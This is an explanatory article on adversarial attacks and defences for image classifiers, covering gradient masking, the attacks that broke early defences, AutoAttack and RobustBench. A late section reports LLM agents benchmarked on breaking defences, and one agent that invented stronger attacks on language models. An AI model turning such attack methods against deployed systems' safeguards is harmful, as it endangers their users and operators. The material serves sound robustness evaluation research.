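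Pushing pixels towards 0 and 1 also moves images of different classes further apart. To separate this from the other effects, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of binarised and original digits until the distance between classes matched that of smoothed digits. At the distance for smoothing level 3, the network's prediction stayed the same under attack for 98.6% of the binarised digits, 94.6% of the original ones and 91.3% of the smoothed ones. Distance between classes cannot explain this ordering, but a threshold can explain at least the first figure. The binarised digits still have pixels of about 0.09 and 0.91 after the contrast is reduced, so a threshold at 0.5 undoes any change of up to 0.3. Smoothing moves some pixels close enough to 0.5 for such a change to push them across the threshold.

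Ding and colleagues did not find a full explanation. Networks trained on binarised MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 differed in how much they gained from extra training images, even though both datasets are binary.

### Binary data can require fewer training images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason why robust classification can be easier on binary data. It compares two artificial datasets, each with two classes and d values per example. In the Gaussian model, each example is the average for its class plus Gaussian noise in every value. In the Bernoulli model, every value is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. With suitable noise levels, a single training example from either model is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on unmodified data.

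Robustness separates the two. In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows roughly as

ε² · √d.

A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of n training examples and the noise has standard deviation σ. Each weight then has a random error of about σ/√n. On unmodified data these errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that the errors add up to a shift of about ε · d · σ/√n. The average score for a correct answer is about d, so the attack stops working only when εσ/√n is well below 1, which means n must be larger than about ε²σ². At the highest noise level that still allows learning from one example, σ² is proportional to √d.

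This calculation covers only one learning method, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can improve on it by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of d. The difficulty comes from the data, so a better network would not remove it.

Linear classifiers also need many more examples to learn to be robust in the Bernoulli model, where each value is -1 or 1. But a threshold at 0 undoes every change smaller than 1, so a classifier that applies it first can learn to be robust from a single example. A change of 1 in this model corresponds to 0.5 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1.

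The experiments agree with the theory. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed threshold-like filters, and the network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, the filters gave nearly the best robust accuracy known at the time, even without adversarial training. The same kind of filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 47% of attacked test images, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

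### Comparing scores across datasets

The adversarially trained networks of Ding and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 95.1% on MNIST and 43.2% on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap comes from the pixel values, since much of the CIFAR-10 network's weakness disappeared when its pixels became more binary. The greater complexity of photographs also matters, since robust accuracy was still only 79.7% on binary photographs, compared with 98.1% on binary digits.

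A network may get a high L∞ robustness score on MNIST only because it has learned to threshold pixel values. Mądry and colleagues found thresholding filters in their adversarially trained MNIST network, and Schmidt and colleagues suspect that thresholding explains many other successful MNIST defences. A new defence should at least beat plain binarisation on MNIST, and it needs a separate test on images with many intermediate pixel values.

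A dataset that is harder to classify is not always a harder test of robustness. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, with a version that showed only the outlines. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was lower on the outlines (88.3%) than on the full pictures (92.7%). After adversarial training, however, robust accuracy was higher on the outlines (86.6%) than on the full pictures (65.3%).

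Robust accuracy at the same ε may not be comparable even between two sets of similar photographs. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 brighter or darker by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Ordinary networks classified all the versions about equally well, but robust accuracy varied widely. Changing the brightness this way changes the differences between pixel values, while ε stays fixed. Two dark shades of 0.1 and 0.2 end up 0.13 apart at a power of 0.6 but only 0.07 apart at 1.4, and the attacker can move each by 0.031 in both cases.

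## Why did many early robustness scores turn out to be too high?

A robust accuracy score depends on the attack used to measure it. Many early defences made the standard attacks fail without removing the adversarial perturbations, and their designers took this as evidence of robustness. Other researchers then adapted the attacks to each defence and found the perturbations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls this a persistent cycle. Its examples are ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded, seven of nine defences from a single conference in 2018, and thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020.

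### Hiding half of the pixels

*Random Feature Nullification for Adversary Resistant Deep Architecture* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) proposed a defence that hides a random share of each input from the network. Each image is multiplied by a random mask of 0s and 1s, which sets the hidden pixels to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. This masking continues when the network is in use, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. Dropout, an older technique, also switches off random parts of a network, but only during training.

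In the 2016 version, the software hides each pixel independently with the same probability. In a comparison of malware defences, *HashTran-DNN* (2018) describes the method as also drawing the share of hidden features from a bell curve for each input. In their 2017 revision, Wang and colleagues used an average share of 50% for images, which gave the highest accuracy under attack of the rates they tried. For malware they chose 80%. Their malware data is sparse, meaning most features are 0 for any one program, so the detector stayed accurate even with 90% of the features hidden.

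They attack images with FGSM, which adds φ · sign(g) directly to the image, where φ is the scale parameter. This is possible because pixel values are real numbers. Malware features are binary, so the malware attacker may only add features, and at most ten. The table gives the accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from the 2017 version.

| Dataset | Network | No attack | φ = 0.15 | φ = 0.25 | φ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
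| MNIST | Standard | 98.43% | 8.19% | 0.56% | 0.01% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 98.61% | 19.51% | 3.86% | 0.96% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 97.46% | 67.68% | 28.37% | 7.62% |
| MNIST | Nullification | 96.78% | 83.69% | 71.44% | 60.69% |
| MNIST | Nullification and adversarial training | 96.11% | 91.28% | 84.92% | 78.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 73.59% | 19.48% | 13.51% | 10.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 81.07% | 17.43% | 16.59% | 16.40% |
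| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.62% | 33.97% | 19.76% | 13.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nullification | 74.02% | 67.85% | 51.89% | 41.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nullification and adversarial training | 74.12% | 71.03% | 55.49% | 49.84% |

The malware results follow a similar pattern:

| Malware detector | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Dropout | 93.16% | 13.96% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 26.07% |
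| Nullification | 93.08% | 62.30% |
| Nullification and adversarial training | 94.81% | 68.77% |

On these figures, nullification is an excellent defence. It lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10, and it beats adversarial training by a wide margin on all three datasets.

The paper's text gives 74.12% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, but its table lists that figure as the clean accuracy and 71.03% as the accuracy under attack. The two versions also describe different MNIST networks, with hidden layers of 100 units in 2016 and 784 in 2017, yet their results under attack for the standard and dropout networks are identical to two decimal places. Wang and colleagues may have carried the old figures over. The results for nullification did change, with accuracy at φ = 0.35 rising from 33.85% in 2016 to 60.69% in 2017.

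Wang and colleagues do not state the range of their inputs. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a φ of 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Their network would then keep 67.85% accuracy against perturbations of that size, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255. Such a large advantage for such a simple defence is a good reason to examine the attack. The adversarially trained networks in the table are also weak baselines. If the range is again 0 to 1, the MNIST network kept 28.37% accuracy at 0.25, whereas the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 95.6% under FGSM at 0.3.

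### An attacker with a single mask

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a network with a random mask in it. They say the attacker can at best draw one mask, compute the gradient with that mask in place and take one step. The network then draws another mask when it classifies the result. If each mask hides half of the pixels, the attacker changes only half of them and the network's mask hides half of those changes, so about a quarter of the full perturbation remains. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot have much effect. They even describe their scores as a lower bound on robustness, because the attacker knows everything about the network.

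An attacker who knows how the software draws masks can't predict the network's next one, but can draw many masks, compute a gradient with each and average the results. The average gives a direction for changing the pixels that works well across masks in general.

A linear model illustrates how much the choice matters. It is not a measurement of Wang and colleagues' networks. Suppose an image has n pixels, the mean absolute weight is m, and each mask keeps a share q of the pixels. With one mask, the gradient is zero for every hidden pixel, so the attacker leaves those pixels alone. With enough masks, the attacker learns the sign of every weight and changes every pixel. On average, the two attacks shift the score by

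one mask: φ · q² · m · n

many masks: φ · q · m · n.

The one-mask attack therefore has q times the effect of the averaged attack. At q = 0.5, it needs φ = 0.30 to match the averaged attack at φ = 0.15.

For example, suppose an image has 784 pixels, the weights have magnitude 0.05, φ is 0.15, and the correct class leads by 4 when all the pixels are visible. The network's mask halves this lead to 2 on average. The one-mask attack lowers it by 1.47, so the answer usually stays correct. The averaged attack lowers it by 2.94, which is enough to change the answer. On average, the mask halves both the lead and the effect of the averaged perturbation, so in this model it gives no protection against the averaged attack.

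Averaging also takes little compute. At q = 0.5, the chance that ten masks all hide a given pixel is 1 in 1,024, so ten gradients are enough to find the sign of the weight for all but about one of the 784 pixels. An attacker needs more gradients for a deep network, because the gradient for one pixel also depends on which other pixels the mask has hidden.

If the real networks behaved like the linear model, an averaged attack at φ = 0.15 would lower accuracy as much as the original attack at 0.30. Accuracy would then be roughly 66% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10, halfway between the table's figures for 0.25 and 0.35. Taking many steps instead of one would probably lower accuracy further.

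Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the image experiments with such an attack, so the true figures are unknown. Podschwadt and Takabi retested the defence only on malware. The closest image experiment is in Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran's *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with a random share of the colour values missing, anywhere from none to all. It was 83.0% accurate with 90% of the values missing, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images. They attacked it with PGD, averaging the gradient over ten masks at each step. Their limits were 16/255 under L∞ and 1 under L2 for pixel values from −1 to 1, equivalent to the usual 8/255 and 0.5 for values from 0 to 1.

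Hosseini and colleagues report that dropping pixels still improved robustness under L0, L2 and L∞, and that higher drop rates helped more. This is some evidence that hiding pixels does more than mislead an attacker who uses only one mask. However, ten masks are few at a drop rate of 90%, since about 35% of the values will be missing from all ten and get no gradient in that step. They suggest that dropping pixels helps because the attacker has to spread a limited budget over pixels that may be dropped. This explanation fits L0 and L2 better than L∞, where each value has its own limit and the attacker loses nothing by changing them all.

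### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common such mistakes were. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Each had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking: their gradients were useless to an attacker, but the adversarial perturbations still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially, under the limits their designers had chosen.

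"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance when the defence rounds its inputs. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random, as with nullification. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because the defence passes the image through a very long series of computations.

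The table compares some of the designers' figures with those of Athalye and colleagues. The perturbation limit is 0.031 under L∞ in every row except the last, which uses a small L2 limit.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
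| PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Best of several image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had reported. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.031, and the other kept 15% under perturbations of up to 0.015.

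### Averaging over the randomness

Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging described above. At each step, the attacker runs the defence several times, computes a gradient each time and uses the average gradient to change the image.

Stochastic activation pruning, which resembles nullification, switches off random neurons in every layer while the network is in use. Its designers, like Wang and colleagues, had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one. They also had to fix the gradient computation, which failed when it divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs.

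"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding as a defense, considered an attacker who averages over a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns. It dismissed an attack on more patterns as "computationally impossible". According to Athalye and colleagues, the perturbations from the small set were too specific to those patterns. They drew new patterns during the attack instead, which lowered accuracy to zero.

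Plain averaging can also be too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied classifiers that apply random changes to an image, such as blurring, rotating or recolouring it, before labelling it. They tuned such a defence to be as robust as possible. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, its accuracy at a limit of 16/255 was 70.79% under the averaging attack and 6.34% under their own attack.

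Random transformations can make the gradient so noisy that an average of ten gradients still points in a poor direction. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the logits before computing the loss, and used the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class as the loss. They also gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary less between transformations, and combined each new gradient with those from earlier steps. Combining gradients was not enough by itself and left accuracy at 23%. The other changes without it left accuracy at 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

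On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller. At 8/255, accuracy was 33.83% under plain averaging and 29.91% under the new attack, so a good part of the robustness was real. Under AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks, accuracy was 61.13% even with averaging. One reason for this higher figure is that AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, and a random classifier may get the same image right on the next run.

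A random defence may work for reasons other than its randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares three random defences with deterministic versions of them. Under PGD, the deterministic versions were about as robust as the originals. They are also easier to test, since an attacker does not have to average over the randomness.

### Replacing steps that have no gradient

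Thermometer encoding shows how a defence can shatter gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every level the value exceeds. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the string unchanged, and raising it past 0.7 flips one digit. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with a simple threshold. The designers wanted to make the network less linear because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity. They tested the defence with their own attack, which operated on the encoded digits.

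Athalye and colleagues used a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass, so the network's answer and loss are the real ones. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a similar, smooth function. For level k of l, they used

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive number up to 1 recovers the code 1111110000. (The paper uses "floor", which would round these numbers down to 0.) The smooth version has a slope of 1 wherever the code has a 1, so the attacker can see which way to move the pixel. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth version on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker, because the attacker was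 then working on a different network.

Without adversarial training, a network with thermometer encoding had an accuracy of 1% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained on perturbations from the designers' weak attack and had not learned to resist stronger ones.

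When a defence cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, the attacker can compute the backward pass as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG compression this way. They combined this approximation, BPDA, with averaging to attack image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of unperturbed photographs, and a method that drops random pixels and fills them in again.

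But a bad approximation can also make a defence look more robust than it is. The original evaluation of BaRT, a defence with a large set of random transformations, used BPDA by training a small network to imitate each transformation and taking gradients through these networks. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and found that this attack left it with 52.32% accuracy. Ignoring the transformations on the backward pass left 36.49%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed left 25.24%. Part of the problem was that each output pixel of the small network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not imitate cropping, which moves pixels much further across a 224×224 image.

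### Defensive distillation and other vanishing gradients

The best-known early failure was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015. The method changes the softmax by first dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender:

1. trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100;
2. trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as its labels;
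3. sets the temperature of the second network back to 1 and puts it into use.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation lowered the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to less than 0.5% on one of their networks. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with the methods described earlier and succeeded every time.

The third step explains both results. Suppose that at a temperature of 100, the second network has learned to make the correct class about 148 times as likely as its nearest rival. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the two logits differ by about 5 × 100 = 500. When the temperature goes back to 1, the rival's probability becomes about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records this probability as 0. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient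 of the loss is 0 in every direction, so an attack that relies on this gradient cannot start.

Returning the temperature to 1 made the perturbations harder to find but did not remove any of them. The logits still change when the pixels do, so an attacker can divide them by 100 again before the softmax, or work on them directly, as Carlini and Wagner's function f does. Dividing all ten logits by the same number does not change which is largest, so a perturbation that fools the rescaled network also fools the one in use.

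Wang and colleagues cite this failure as a reason for their own defence, and argue that a good defence must hold even when the attacker knows its design. They meant nullification to meet that standard, but did not test it against an attack designed for it.

Two ICLR 2018 defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, appeared strong because their long computations made gradient-based attacks difficult. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild the image pixel by pixel, searching for a more probable image within a fixed distance of the input. Its designers thought that attacking the whole process would take too much computation and that the gradients would vanish before reaching the input. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by approximating the gradient with BPDA. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

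Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the network can produce. A perfect version of the defence would return these unchanged and fail completely. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which happens to disrupt the attack. Their second attack succeeded on 45% of the digits, so they count Defense-GAN as only partially broken.

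### Signs of a faulty test

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation may be.
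- A much larger limit does not make the attack much more successful.

An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger perturbation limit should never do worse, so results in which one does are contradictory. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, for example, a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but perturbations made for a different network reduced it to 67%.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works, and the tests by Wang and colleagues were too limited to reveal most of the signs that a score is too high. They used only single-step attacks on images, so there are no multi-step results to compare, and they stopped at φ = 0.35, before the point where every MNIST classifier should fail.

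Athalye and colleagues ask designers to attempt an adaptive attack, built after every detail of the defence is fixed. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. A classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

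### Recent defences

The same mistakes continued after 2018. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. It had withstood several leading attacks, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the noise and the combining severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive attacks lowered its accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

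An earlier version of that evaluation had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit, so its figures for the defence were wrong. The corrected figures still show that the defence's original robustness claims were far too high.

Some defences that alter their input can resist adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One, based on the Hyperprior compression model, masked its gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Models that fill in realistic detail when they reconstruct the image lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. At the largest perturbation limit, 16/255, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than those using the true one, which suggests that some masking remained.

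It is not yet clear whether the score of one defence from September 2026 is too high. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 86.81% on clean images to 76.10% under an L∞ attack with 100 steps of PGD, five restarts and gradients averaged over five runs. The paper also reports attacks that use no gradients and attacks transferred from another network, which is far more than Wang and colleagues did. But it acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score. Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand steps against their random defence, so 100 steps with five gradients each may not be enough here. Until someone designs an attack specifically for this classifier, 76.10% is best treated as an upper bound.

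### AI agents that test defences

Designing an attack for every new defence takes expert time, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents can do it. An agent here is a large language model that can read files and write and run programs. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defences for agents to break. They started from 612,495 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, leaving 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches people to test robustness.

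The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within the usual L∞ limits. An attack succeeds if it brings accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. In March 2025, the best agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 11 of the 51 real defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but fewer real defences (the paper gives the total as six in one place and nine in another).

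Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four stages, which shows where they failed. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Old software caused many of the failures, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. In other cases, the agent had a gradient that was no use for an attack and never worked out how to fix it. Obfuscated gradients therefore misled the agents much as they had misled human researchers.

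The scores rose within months. In the July 2025 version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, while a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. No newer scores appear to be public, and these are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

An agent cannot be expected to reach 100%, because some of the defences may be robust. For instance, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept just over half of its clean accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, so the attack would count as a failure on this benchmark even though it worked properly. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, and that their results should not be used to judge the original methods.

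Agents can invent attacks as well as apply known ones. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that an agent improved on existing attacks against language models and produced algorithms that outperformed every published one in their comparison.

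## How does a standard benchmark measure robustness today?

The usual benchmark for CIFAR-10 is RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every classifier in its ranking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench also lists the result of any stronger attack found against a particular classifier.

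### Two gradient attacks that set their own step size

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a minimum test that needs no tuning, because designers often tested their defences with badly chosen attack settings, such as the step size in PGD. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, and the best step size differs from network to network.

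Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. For an L∞ limit of ε and 100 steps, it works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross a pixel's whole permitted range.
2. Move as in PGD, but give the new step a weight of 75% and add 25% of the previous move.
3. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step size stayed the same at that check.
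5. After halving, go back to the image with the highest loss so far.

When each pixel may change by at most 8 stored levels, the step size starts at 16 levels, and four halvings reduce it to one. The attack therefore explores widely at first and then refines the best image it has found. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced accuracy more than any of the six PGD versions on 32 of the networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where PGD worked best with an extremely large step.

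AutoAttack runs APGD with two different losses. The first is cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The second is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 9 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the next two, the DLR is −5/8, or −0.625. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged but increases the difference between the top two logits from 5 to 500. The DLR is positive when the classifier gives a wrong answer.

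The DLR run uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10. This takes longer than the untargeted version but finds more perturbations. One CIFAR-10 network had 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one.

### A boundary attack and a query-only attack

The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the logits as linear near the current image. Under L∞, the distance to the boundary with another class is then the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their gradients. If the gap is 5 and the sum is 250, the boundary is about 0.02 away.

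FAB finds the point on that boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original image. It moves to a weighted average of the two points, which keeps the perturbation small, and goes slightly further to make sure it crosses the boundary. When the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. FAB can succeed where a poor step size or the scale of the logits stops PGD, because it has no step size to choose and multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't affect it.

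Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the fourth attack in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. It changes the pixels inside a randomly placed square, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. AutoAttack allows it up to 5,000 queries per image. Masked gradients do not affect it, but it is usually weaker than the other three attacks on CIFAR-10.

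### An image has to survive all four

AutoAttack runs the attacks in this order, and each one tries only the images that the network still labels correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in the guide to the benchmark's software, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and only the two APGD attacks. The network labels 46 images correctly before the attacks. The cross-entropy attack makes it mislabel 19 of these, and the DLR attack makes it mislabel one of the remaining 27. The network still labels 26 of the 50 images correctly, or 52%, compared with 58% after a simple PGD attack from Foolbox.

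The table shows accuracy under each of four attacks and under all four together. The perturbation limit is 0.3 for MNIST and either 8/255 or 0.031 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
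| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Every attack except the DLR version of APGD fails badly on at least one network. The cross-entropy attack hardly affects the neural level sets network, and FAB finds no adversarial examples on k-Winners-Take-All. Even when the attacks are about equally strong, they succeed on different images. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 24 images withstood the DLR attack but not the other three.

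Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, and for 48 of them it reduced accuracy below what the designers had reported. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure the designers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts.

For one small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 32.24% against any allowed perturbation, and the accuracy measured under AutoAttack was 32.64%. AutoAttack therefore missed perturbations that cause misclassification for at most 40 of the 10,000 test images. This is reassuring, but the network was unusually easy to analyse because its designers had trained it for such proofs.

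### What the warnings mean

AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient attacks, which on CIFAR-10 is more than 20 images. Square Attack is a black-box attack and the gradient attacks are white-box, and Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming white-box attacks as a sign of gradient masking.

Other warnings mean that the standard attacks cannot reliably test this kind of classifier, for example because it is random. AutoAttack has a separate version for random classifiers that averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein (2020) include only the two APGD attacks in this version. They found FAB unsuitable because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so a small random variation can undo them.

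A warning means the true robust accuracy may be well below the score. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because a defence can disrupt the gradient attacks without making Square Attack the strongest of the four.

### The rules of RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes the datasets and perturbation limits so that scores from different papers are comparable. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both CIFAR datasets use the usual limits of 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. ImageNet uses a limit of 4/255 under L∞, on a fixed selection of 5,000 images. The benchmark also ranks classifiers on ordinary image damage such as fog, which involves no attacker.

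The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, although the designers can ask the organisers not to publish the network. RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, for instance because they round their inputs. An attacker can approximate the missing gradients, but the right approximation depends on the defence.
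- Classifiers that use randomness when labelling an image. Their answers vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through the whole search is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may discourage research on such defences, and say they will relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. The randomised classifier from September 2026, which scored 76.10%, would not qualify for the ranking.

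*VanillaBench* criticises RobustBench for leaving out undefended baselines. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes one undefended network, in last place, but a single network cannot show how much clean accuracy each design loses when it is made robust.

### Why there are two accuracy columns

One column of the ranking gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and another gives the lowest accuracy anyone has reported to the organisers. The organisers rank the entries by the second column. The table shows three entries for which the two columns differ substantially.

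| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the best-known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with approximated gradients |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus perturbations made for the original network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD, and Square Attack with 30 restarts |

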